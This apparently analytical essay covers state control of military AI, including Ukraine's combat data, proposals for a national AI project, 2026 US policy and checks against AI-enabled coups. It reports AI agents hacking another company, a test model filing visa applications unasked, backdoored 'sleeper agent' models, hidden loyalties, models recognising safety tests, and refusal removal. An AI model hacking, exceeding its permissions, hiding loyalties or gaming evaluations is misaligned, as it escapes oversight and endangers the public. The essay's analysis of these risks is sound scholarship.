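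Ukraine's government treats its combat data as something to trade. In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, the new defence minister and former head of the digital ministry, announced that allies would be able to train AI on it. In March his ministry opened a platform for this, with millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights. The platform is designed to let partners train models without receiving the underlying database. A related project, the Brave1 Dataroom, runs on Palantir's software and gives Ukrainian developers a secure place to train models, at first for intercepting attack drones.

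Keeping the database in Ukraine protects the country's bargaining position, since a partner that wants newer images has to return to Ukraine for them. But it does not give Ukraine control over models trained on the data. A trained model's weights hold the benefit of the data, and Ukraine cannot take that back if an ally later ends its support. An agreement that gave Ukraine a working copy of every model trained on its data would protect it better.

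Ukraine's front-line units have unusual influence over what the state buys. Under a government scheme, a drone unit uploads video of each successful strike, officials verify it, and the unit receives points to spend on drones and other equipment in Brave1 Market, an online marketplace. A destroyed tank has been worth 40 points. A company whose drone fails in combat loses orders within weeks, without any change to official requirements. The videos also provide a steady supply of confirmed examples for training AI.

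The ministry still decides how many points each type of target earns. In 2025 it raised the reward for killing a Russian soldier from six points to 12, which gave units more reason to target infantry. The points therefore give the ministry indirect influence over targeting, much as a commander has when setting a targeting system's ranking criteria. They can also distort priorities, because a unit that needs drones may prefer a target that scores well on video to one that would help a neighbouring brigade more.

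In Ukraine, war has made control over military software more scattered. Delta, the military's shared map of the battlefield, grew out of volunteers' work and now belongs to the defence ministry. But many drones carry small models that keep following a target after the radio link fails. Each drone takes a copy of the model's weights to the front, where neither the developer nor the ministry can withdraw it and Russian troops may recover it from the wreckage.

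Ukraine also depends on foreign services that others can cut off. In March 2025 the US government suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images supplied through an American programme and paused intelligence sharing. Both resumed within days. The US government could suspend access to the images because it ran the programme, even though Maxar, the company that took them, had no dispute with Ukraine.

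The table answers the four questions of control for each arrangement, as far as public information allows.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights? | Who runs it from day to day? | Who sets the rules of use? | Who can stop or withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: open-weight model on a PLA network | The PLA or its contractor, and anyone else with a copy | The PLA or its contractor | The PLA and the Communist Party | The PLA, but not the developer |
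| NATO and Britain: Palantir platforms | Not public, and varies with the model | Military staff, with Palantir's support | The buyer, within its contracts | The buyer; Palantir when a contract ends; probably Washington |
| France: Mistral models on ministry machines | The ministry and Mistral | AMIAD and the services | The ministry, within the agreement | The ministry; Mistral can withhold new versions |
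| Israel: its own targeting systems | The military | The military | The military | The military |
| Israel: AI services on Azure | Microsoft, as host | Microsoft, with Unit 8200 as user | Microsoft, through its terms | Either side, as Microsoft showed in 2025 |
| Ukraine: models on drones | The developer, and every unit with a drone | Front-line units | The defence ministry and commanders | Commanders, until a drone is launched or lost |
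| Ukraine: allies' models trained on its data | The ally or its developer | The ally | The ally, within its agreement with Ukraine | The ally; Ukraine can only withhold new data |

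## A single state-run AI project: precedents, proposals and objections

Israel's Unit 8200 reportedly trained its own language model, but no government is publicly known to run a project that trains frontier models. Such a project could merge a defence establishment with an AI programme on the largest scale. Several writers expect or want the United States to start one, and they and their critics usually compare it to the Manhattan Project.

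### Two American precedents

The US Army took over the Manhattan Project in 1942 from the civilian scientists who had begun it. By the end of 1945 the project had cost about $2 billion. Around 125,000 people worked on it at its peak, most of them on contractors' payrolls. The University of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos, and the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The government owned the plants and everything they produced.

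After the war Congress had to decide who would take over the Manhattan Project. The War Department supported a bill that would have let serving officers run its successor, and many of the project's scientists campaigned against it. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed in August 1946, instead created the Atomic Energy Commission, led by five civilians. The Army handed over its laboratories and plants at the start of 1947. Despite its civilian leadership, the commission still mainly made bombs in its early years.

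SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was a network of computers that combined radar reports and guided fighter aircraft towards incoming bombers. The Air Force wanted it after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed the system at Lincoln Laboratory, which it ran for the armed forces, and IBM built the computers. An offshoot of the RAND Corporation wrote most of the programs. MIT did not want to look after the network indefinitely, so in 1958 it moved several hundred staff into a new non-profit company, MITRE.

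IBM earned about $500 million from SAGE in the 1950s and learned to mass-produce magnetic-core memory, which it then used in its commercial computers. In 1964 IBM paid MIT $13 million for rights to the core-memory patent. The Air Force got a working network, but Paul Edwards argues in *The Closed World* (1996) that SAGE was obsolete before it was finished, because missiles were replacing the bombers it was meant to stop.

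| | Manhattan Project | SAGE | US frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The Army | Mainly the Air Force | Investors and civilian customers |
| Who owns the result? | The government | The Air Force, though MIT held a key patent and IBM kept the know-how | The developers |
| Who employs the experts? | Universities and industrial contractors | MIT, IBM, RAND's offshoot and MITRE | The developers |
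| Who sets the rules? | The Army, then the civilian commission | The Air Force | The developers, within the law and their contracts |

In both precedents the state relied on outside experts but paid for nearly everything, which gave it the right to decide what they built.

### Why frontier AI is different

Mint's opinion article *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* argues that the crucial difference between the bomb project and AI development is that Washington began the bomb project, oversaw all of it and understood the science. The historian Tooze writes in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, a column in Arabic, that research spending has moved from public to private budgets since the Cold War, and that the leading figures in AI are businesspeople with large conflicts of interest. He adds that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear arms between 1940 and 1996, and that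 private contractors received much of this money and worked to keep Washington alarmed so that it kept coming. State funding would therefore not remove the profit motive from an AI project.

The civilian market also makes a takeover harder. The Army had no customers to supply in 1943, but a government that took over Anthropic would have to keep selling programming tools to banks and foreign companies, or replace revenue that was running at $47 billion a year in May 2026.

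An AI model's weights are also much easier to steal than a bomb factory. Klaus Fuchs's information saved Soviet scientists time, but their government still had to build reactors and separate plutonium. Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. This strengthens the case for guarding a frontier AI project as a weapons laboratory is guarded, although a government can pay for guards without owning the project.

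### The case for a national project

The best-known argument for a government project is in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He forecasts that the US government will become heavily involved by 2027 or 2028, once officials realise that superintelligence is close and would decide wars. He cares less about the project's legal form than about its chain of command. It might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the government, AI developers and cloud companies. He expects the few hundred most important researchers to end up working at a secure site.

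Aschenbrenner believes that no start-up can protect its weights and research secrets from a determined foreign intelligence service. He also thinks a secure American lead over China would leave time to make the system safe, since a project one year ahead could spend some months on testing without falling behind. The security argument is stronger, because governments know how to provide guards, background checks and isolated networks. But governments lose secrets too, and in 2015 the US personnel agency admitted that hackers had taken records on more than 21 million people. The time argument assumes that leaders who created a project to win a race would agree to slow down near the end.

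In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar idea its leading recommendation. It urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at every mental task. The plan was less like the Manhattan Project than its name suggested. Congress would authorise the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which would remain private. The Pentagon would give the project's orders a "DX" rating, which requires suppliers to fill them before all others. The commission offered little evidence that China was racing to build AGI. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was then a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which could have gained business from such a programme.

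A different case comes from the political left. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country cannot leave to oligarchs. He does not want to rescue the companies' investors, and in a follow-up column, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he proposes giving the owners "$20 and bus fare". He objects that the industry is already embedding itself in the security agencies, but if the government nationalised a developer on national security grounds, one of those agencies would probably own it. His plan would need something like the 1946 commission, with rules that kept it from becoming mainly a supplier of weapons.

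### How much computing power a state could gather

Estimates of the project's possible size differ partly because they are based on different assumptions about chips and dates. In *How Big Could an "AI Manhattan Project" Get?* (2025), Arden Berg and Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI start from the share of national income that the United States spent on the Apollo Moon programme at its peak. Aschenbrenner extends the trend in the largest computing clusters, which he expects companies to build even before the state steps in. Both count chips in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia processor that came into wide use in 2023.

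| Estimate | Chips (H100 equivalents) | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho: national project at the end of 2027 | 27 million | 7.4 gigawatts | About $240 billion a year |
| Aschenbrenner: largest cluster around 2028 | 10 million | 10 gigawatts | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Aschenbrenner: largest cluster around 2030 | 100 million | 100 gigawatts | More than $1 trillion |

Berg and Ho calculate that their project could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training required. They assume newer, more efficient chips, so their project needs less power than Aschenbrenner's smaller 2028 cluster.

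Spending $240 billion a year would have been extraordinary in 2020, but by 2025 the largest cloud companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure. A state project would therefore gain more by pooling their chips than by outspending them. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has five million AI processors, which belong to many owners. If each one matches an H100, together they would provide about a fifth of the computing power of Berg and Ho's project.

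Taking chips away from customers would speed up development less than one might expect. According to an estimate in *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column in Townhall, frontier developers use less than 40 per cent of their computing power to answer users' requests. If the figure were 40 per cent, cutting off every customer would increase a developer's computing power for research and training by two-thirds. That might bring the next model forward by some months, but it would also end the revenue that funds the following model.

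### Deterrence as an alternative

A national project might also provoke the countries it is meant to beat. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, make this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They accept that a state with sole control of a superintelligence might dominate all others, but conclude that its rivals would act before that happened. A huge data centre in the desert would be visible from space, and China could respond by spying on the project, corrupting its training runs, attacking its power supply or, as a last resort, bombing it.

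"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that no great power should expect to complete a bid for superintelligence, because its rivals can sabotage it. The paper calls this condition mutual assured AI malfunction. Instead of a national project, it recommends that states make the threat of sabotage credible, keep data centres away from cities to limit casualties, and agree on inspections. It also recommends that governments keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, and compete by using AI in their economies and armed forces.

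Nuclear deterrence works partly because missile launches are easy to detect, whereas a training run that is about to produce a superintelligence may look like any other, especially if the developer spreads it over several sites. Sabotage can delay a project, but it cannot remove what the researchers have learned. Leaving development to companies would not necessarily make the data centres safe, because a foreign government may see little difference between a Pentagon project and a private one whose models the Pentagon uses. An official project would, however, remove any doubt about a data centre's purpose.

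### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a broader objection in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They argue that a government would race for superintelligence only if it believed the winner would gain decisive power over everyone else. If it is right about that power, the race creates three great dangers, which grow with the incentive to race: a rival facing permanent defeat has reason to start a war, people may lose control of such a powerful system, and whoever commands it may escape democratic limits.

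They describe the result as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it believes the other will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Which dilemma applies depends on how risky it is to race alone, as an invented example shows. Suppose a state values both sides holding back at 10, both racing at 2, and holding back while its rival races at 0. Racing alone is worth 15 if all goes well and 0 if it ends in war or loss of control, so if the chance of such a disaster is *q*, its expected value is 15(1 − *q*).

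If *q* is 10 per cent, racing alone is worth 13.5, so the state should race whatever its rival does. If *q* is 60 per cent, racing alone is worth only 6, and the best reply to a rival that holds back is to do the same. The state should then hold back if it thinks the rival is at least one-third likely to hold back. The first case gives way to the second when *q* reaches one-third.

Supporters and opponents of a national project disagree mostly about how risky it would be. Aschenbrenner thinks a well-run project with a comfortable lead could keep the risk acceptable, while Katzke and Futerman disagree. Nobody has a reliable way to measure the risk beforehand. Even if Katzke and Futerman are right, cooperation requires rival states to check whether each is holding back, which is much harder with software than with missile silos.

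### One project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by the Oxford research organisation Forethought, compares the present group of competing companies with a single project and tentatively concludes that several projects would be better. It does not address whether the West should race to build AGI.

A merger would end the race among Western companies, which might leave more time for safety work. But it would pool their chips and researchers, and China might respond by speeding up its efforts. Forethought considers the overall effect on racing uncertain. It worries most about concentration of power, because one project without rivals could grow far stronger than any other institution, and its leaders could use it to seize power. Several competing companies can limit one another's power, offer customers a choice and expose one another's mistakes.

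A single project could be more or less secure than several separate developers. Suppose that four developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of losing their model weights to a foreign service in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 34 per cent, so a single project would be safer if its own chance of a theft were lower than that. It could be much better protected, but every foreign service would concentrate on it, and a successful thief would get the best model in the Western world instead of one of four similar ones. Forethought's comparison also allows for stricter security rules for all developers, which would achieve part of what Aschenbrenner wants without a merger.

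Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who work at or with Los Alamos, take a position between the two in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. They also look to the early nuclear age, but mainly for the many new institutions it produced. They want the government's weapons laboratories to use AI agents on a very large scale to search for discoveries that could threaten the country, such as ways to break codes. They estimate that testing a thousand new algorithms of one kind costs a few hundred dollars, and a single success could matter enormously. They recommend closer partnerships with AI companies for the models themselves. Los Alamos would benefit from this plan, but the plan does show that a state can run secret AI research on a large scale with models it does not own.

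### How near US policy comes

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is the closest to a national project in name. In the order that created it in November 2025, President Trump compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The department is to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories, which include Los Alamos, into one platform for AI-assisted research on subjects such as fusion and new materials. In December 2025 it signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia.

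The companies take part voluntarily. The department can decide who uses its data and on what terms, including who owns any resulting discoveries, but the order gives it no authority over a developer's own models. Townhall reports that several leading developers have committed $2.4 billion in computing to the mission. If that figure is right, it is about 1 per cent of what Berg and Ho's project would cost in a year.

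The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a non-binding agreement on AI developers' own conduct. Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026, two months after OpenAI agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an overview by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a single page with four commitments. Each company promised internal controls to monitor its models and keep them from hacking, a team to check those controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results.

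The government does not appoint the auditors or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord contains no penalty for missing these dates. Its signatories accepted only that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which host models for the Pentagon, did not sign the accord.

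A June 2026 order had already set up voluntary government reviews of new models. The government can have a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. Early access lets officials learn what a model can do, but it does not give them the weights or the power to forbid the model's release.

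The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is a committee of officials who keep their other jobs. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and the other leaders are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel agency. It reports to the president and his chief of staff. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* states that it will not operate as an AI research laboratory. Trump had said that he would model it on the Space Force, according to AFP's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026). The comparison is misleading because the Space Force is an armed service that Congress established by law, with its own budget and thousands of personnel.

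The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force asked the president's council of science advisers to assess the risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. According to a White House account relayed in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the Force may instead let the industry set up its own regulatory organisation.

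Its leaders have nevertheless warned developers that they will not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. They issued the warning the week they took up the case of an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. They can enforce it only with the powers of their own offices. Ferguson's commission can investigate a company for deceiving consumers, and Michael influences which models the Pentagon buys. The Justice Department has also formed a task force to coordinate its AI cases and act as the department's main contact with the Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

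Michael is also in charge of building the system through which developers will report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Companies that hope to sell to the Pentagon may hesitate to tell it that a model has escaped their controls. Anthropic has particular reason to worry about how Michael would use such a report, because he wrote the memo that justified its supply-chain designation.

None of these measures gives the government ownership of a frontier developer or command over its research. The $46 billion requested for government-owned AI infrastructure would come closer, but it is only about a fifth of Berg and Ho's annual figure, and Congress has yet to approve it. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* explains that the administration is also working on a "compute roadmap", with the stated aim of ensuring that national security agencies have enough computing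 power to run advanced AI models rather than to train them.

### Does partial integration lead to a merger?

The Manhattan Project shows how quickly limited government involvement can turn into full control. In early 1940 the government gave physicists at Columbia University $6,000 for materials. Less than three years later the Army was running a secret national programme. But by then the country was at war, and no private company was offering to pay for a bomb. The Air Force and IBM, by contrast, worked together on SAGE for years without either absorbing the other. The Air Force could buy what it needed, and IBM had a growing business elsewhere.

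Frontier developers are closer to IBM's position. The Pentagon already has their models on its classified networks, can influence some of their terms and pays a small part of the cost. Each of these arrangements makes ownership less necessary. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon replaced it with competitors instead of taking it over. The government even hires companies to build systems it intends to own. In July 2026 the Pentagon gave Accenture Federal Services an $821 million order for integration work on its War Data Platform, ExecutiveGov reports.

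The response to the Hugging Face attack is also evidence against an early merger. A frontier developer had lost control of its agents, the kind of shock that might have led to a state takeover. Townhall reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling on the industry to "pace the frontier". The administration answered with voluntary audits and a committee. This does not refute Aschenbrenner, who expects the government to step in only in 2027 or 2028.

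For now, partial integration serves mainly as a substitute for merger, but it also makes a later merger easier. Cleared staff, secure data centres and a system for reporting incidents would shorten the time a government needed to take control, and officials who already knew the developers' work would make fewer mistakes in the process. A government would be more likely to attempt a takeover if one developer moved far ahead of the rest, if a foreign service stole a leading model, or if investors stopped funding the work. In the last case, the government might not have to seize anything, because a developer short of money could ask it to take ownership.

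## Who can check a merged military and AI programme

If a government took over a frontier AI developer, the same leaders would command both the soldiers and the software that does part of the soldiers' work. Until now, a leader who wanted to misuse armed force has had to rely on people who could refuse. In August 1991, officials trying to seize power in the Soviet Union ordered the KGB's Alpha Group to storm the Russian parliament building. The group's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days of its start.

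One officer's refusal rarely stops an order from being carried out. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and his army entered the city under other officers. Protection against a coup comes mostly from numbers, because seizing power usually requires thousands of soldiers, police and officials to cooperate. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) adds that workers can resist too, which makes a coup less profitable while the economy depends on them.

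Suppose, for illustration, that a plot fails if any of the people needed to carry it out exposes it, and that each person has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others. With 50 people, the plot has a 0.5 per cent chance of staying secret. With ten the chance is 35 per cent, and with three it is 73 per cent. Real people influence one another, so both refusal and obedience can spread, but plotters who could replace most of the 50 with software would still have far fewer people who might expose them.

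### Three routes to a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of Forethought argue that a small group could use advanced AI to take and hold power, even in a democracy. Loyal AI systems would replace human supporters who might defect. The group's leader could be a president, a general or the head of an AI company. The paper describes three routes: systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to very strong capabilities. According to MINT Lab, Davidson and colleagues expect the conditions for such a coup to arise within a decade. They are mainly concerned with systems more capable than those armed forces use now.

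A head of state could openly order that military AI obey him and his appointees, with no built-in limits on which orders it follows. Targeting already takes far fewer staff than it did in 2003, but Maven only proposes targets. Pilots, mechanics and fuel crews still carry out a strike, and holding a capital city takes troops on the streets. Current systems therefore reduce the number of staff who would learn of an unlawful plan more than the number needed to carry it out.

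The refusals in today's models offer little protection against this route. A model that declines legitimate questions about violence might still draft a routine-looking order to move three battalions to the parliament building, because nothing in the order's wording would suggest a crime.

Someone with access to a model's training could give it a hidden loyalty, so that it secretly serves a particular person or group under certain conditions and behaves normally otherwise. Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that such conditional behaviour can survive safety training. Their model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Davidson and colleagues add that a model with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to later models it helps build.

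An inspector's ability to find a hidden loyalty in a model depends on their access to it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the software that graded its answers, then asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, failed. The Pentagon's known tests of Claude also relied on prompts. There is no public evidence that any military model has a hidden loyalty, but such tests would probably not reveal one.

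A few people might gain exclusive access to AI systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. MINT Lab connects this risk to military cyber agents, which a government might build to deter foreign enemies and then use against its own country. Davidson and colleagues warn that hackers with such tools could take control of weapons the armed forces had already deployed, in which case the soldiers' consent would hardly matter.

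The Pentagon buys the best general-purpose models from companies that also sell to others, so it does not appear to have exclusive access to them. The developers come closer to exclusive access, because they can use a new model internally before anyone else has it. A single national project would transfer that head start to the government.

### The developer's veto

A developer that kept control over military uses would create the opposite danger. If AI models did most of a headquarters' staff work, a refusal that the company had trained into the weights would stop every copy at once. Human officers disagree with one another, so an operation usually fails only if many of them object, whereas a company's limit could stop it because a few unelected executives objected. Those executives might also want to please foreign investors or win favours from the government. On this view, a democracy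 that has lawfully decided to defend itself should not need their permission.

The best reply is that a veto lets a company withhold its model but not command anyone. The armed forces keep every soldier and weapon they had before they bought the model. If AI replaces the staff who might have refused an unlawful order, the developer's limits on use may be the only check left outside the chain of command. Elections cannot provide that check in time, because a coup can succeed in days, and an elected leader may be the one attempting it. If a government can demand any lawful use and decide in secret what is lawful, the developer can no longer refuse.

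The government's argument is stronger for ordinary military operations, when working courts and elections can correct a bad decision later, but the developer's is stronger for the rare order that would disable those courts or elections. A few published limits, fixed before the contract begins, would protect against such an order and take much less power from an elected government than giving the developer a right to approve each operation. OpenAI says companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", as quoted by Broadband Breakfast, and supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. In late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast was still asking which uses OpenAI meant.

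### What the existing checks can see and stop

| Check | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Budgets, required reports, secret briefings and subpoenaed documents | Funding, and any use it forbids by law |
| Courts | The evidence in a case that somebody brings | The action that the case challenges |
| Inspectors and auditors | Records and staff inside the department | Nothing directly, because they can only report |
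| Public-records requests | Documents the government agrees or is ordered to release | Nothing directly |
| Officers | The orders they receive | Their own part in carrying them out |
| Developers' employees | The model, but rarely its classified uses | Their own work on it |

Congress has the strongest powers of these six, but it has used them mainly to ask for reports. The defence policy act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to form a steering committee on the most advanced AI and report the committee's findings by 31 January 2027. Under the act, a team must also develop a common method for assessing models, and the department must notify the defence committees when it waives a review of an autonomous weapon. The act bans models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but it does not forbid the Pentagon to use an American model for any particular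 task.

The fiscal 2027 defence bills would add more reporting on AI while speeding up its adoption. The House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 in July 2026. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that it would create a programme to record and fix AI failures across the department. The House committee's version included a framework for approving and deploying models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The Senate version would set up a department-wide system for AI agents and allow a separate command for autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*.

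*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) interprets both bills partly as attempts to rein in the Pentagon. The Senate version restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. This is a mild penalty, but stronger than most reporting requirements carry.

The Senate's trillion-dollar defence bill, which contains AI rules, stalled for reasons unrelated to AI. A motion to begin debate won 50 votes on 14 July, ten short of the 60 it needed, after Democrats objected to the bill's cost and to military action involving Iran. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, the bill and its AI rules will lapse, and members will have to introduce them again.

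The new Congress will have more reason to investigate. Democrats won at least 258 of the 435 House seats and will have a 56-member majority in the Senate, according to Outlook India's *A Third Impeachment?*. Their committees will gain the power to issue subpoenas, and Gulf News' *Can Democrats actually stop Trump?* lists government contracts among the likely subjects of investigation. But an administration can resist a subpoena for a long time. Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer, testified about two years after a House committee first demanded his testimony in 2019. For the most secret defence programmes, the law lets the defence secretary inform only the senior member of each party on each defence committee. Those members may not discuss what they learn with colleagues who understand AI better.

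Courts can order the government to stop, as one did when it blocked Hegseth's wider ban on dealings with Anthropic. But they act only when someone sues, and people may never find out that a secret system has watched or listed them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the people suing could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications.

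AI can also remove the person whom a victim would sue. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note so that the pharmacy withholds a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same, the prisoner could not sue the agent, because the law does not treat it as a person. The pharmacy staff acted in good faith and the state may be immune, so the prisoner might have nobody to sue.

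Inspectors general can enter places that courts and journalists cannot, but they work inside the government they inspect. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. The defense secretary can halt one of the inspector general's investigations on national security grounds, though Congress must be notified. Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) are more independent. They can reveal a shortage of testers or trained staff but cannot order the Pentagon to switch off a system.

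Public-records requests are slower still. The Intercept had to sue to obtain heavily redacted contract records, and agencies can withhold properly classified documents. The Super Intelligence Office publishes a shorter list of its leaders, which makes even a simple inquiry harder. Savan Kong, formerly the Pentagon's first chief experience officer, told Vincent that removing such information during a reorganisation damages trust.

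### The duty to refuse an unlawful order

US military law punishes disobedience only when the order is lawful. Courts-martial presume that an order is lawful unless it is plainly illegal, such as an order to commit a crime, so an officer who refuses a doubtful order risks conviction. An officer who obeys a plainly criminal order can also be punished for the crime. Lieutenant William Calley said he was following orders when he killed civilians at My Lai in 1968, but a court-martial convicted him of murder.

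Refusal is also politically risky. In November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress published a video reminding troops that they can refuse illegal orders. The Pentagon then announced an investigation of one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain. The investigation may discourage junior officers from refusing such orders, for fear of harming their careers.

The duty to refuse unlawful orders works only if the officer can recognise the crime. Soldiers at My Lai could see whom they were shooting, but an officer reviewing a target list sees a label, a location and a recommended weapon, and may have about a minute for each target. If software divides an operation into small tasks, every task can look lawful to the person who performs it. If software takes over the task, the duty no longer applies, because there is no officer to refuse the order and a court-martial cannot try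 a program.

An AI developer's employees have influence as long as the company needs them. Google's staff helped to end its work on Project Maven in 2018, but they could object only because they had found out about it. Engineers with security clearances can see more. Federal law protects employees of defence contractors who report lawbreaking to Congress or an inspector general, but it does not let them give secrets to a newspaper. Employees' influence will shrink if AI systems take over more of the work of building models, because the company will need them less.

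### Training models to follow the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". It would obey the law only when the likely harm to its boss from being caught outweighed the likely gain from breaking it. They compare it to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man" of 1897, who cares about the law only because of the penalties. A human official may behave in the same way, but he also fears going to prison himself. An agent has no such fear, so its makers have to train it to treat the law as binding in itself.

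The proposal also answers part of the objection to a developer's veto. A law-following model would base its refusals on laws that elected legislators had passed and judges could interpret, rather than on a company's values. O'Keefe and colleagues want the government to test agents before using them in dangerous roles and to reject those that fail. They also suggest that courts could annul the decisions of lawless agents, and that AI chips could be designed not to run an agent without a certificate.

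Law-following AI is still a research programme. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises three days of discussion among more than 40 scholars without claiming that they agreed. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, examines whether the law could give an AI agent duties without making it a legal person, and whether law-following AI is technically feasible.

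A model inside a classified programme could recognise an illegal order only if it had the facts that make the order illegal. A commander could withhold those facts or divide the request among several agents, just as the forged note deceived the prison pharmacy. The certificate would also have to apply to the exact weights in use. EdgeRunner removed most of a model's refusals with little loss of ability, so someone could certify one version and run another. An outside inspector could detect the switch by comparing a digital fingerprint of the running weights with that of the approved version, but would need access to the secret servers. The model must also behave in use as it did in the test. Cohen and colleagues (2024), in a paper that MINT Lab reviews, warn that sufficiently capable agents may recognise a safety test and adapt to it.

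The hardest problem is deciding whose reading of the law the model should follow. It could predict how a court would rule, ignoring the chances of bribing the judge or getting a pardon. But many rules that bind the president never reach a court. The president can also issue interpretations that bind the whole executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. In 2002 that office secretly approved brutal interrogation methods, and it withdrew its main opinion two years later. A model that accepted every such opinion would have helped with the interrogations. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require the executive branch to use agents that sometimes reject the president's interpretation.

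A model that followed the courts would also have a weakness, because one district judge's ruling might change the behaviour of every military agent overnight. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, suggests that in a genuine constitutional crisis military AI could do nothing and leave it to human soldiers. This would preserve the older check that soldiers provide, but only if the armed forces still had enough people who could act without the software.

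### Logs, shared access and statutory limits

A log like the one Wei and Shu propose helps only if the people it might embarrass cannot edit it. In a classified programme, a copy would have to go automatically to a body that the programme's commander could not overrule, and that body would need security-cleared inspectors who understood the system. The inspectors would also need specific things to check. MINT Lab suggests the time allowed for each review, whether staff can challenge an output, and whether the log connects a recommendation to the rules of engagement. Such records could expose months of unlawful surveillance, but they would do little against a three-day coup unless the inspectors were alerted during it and had someone to call.

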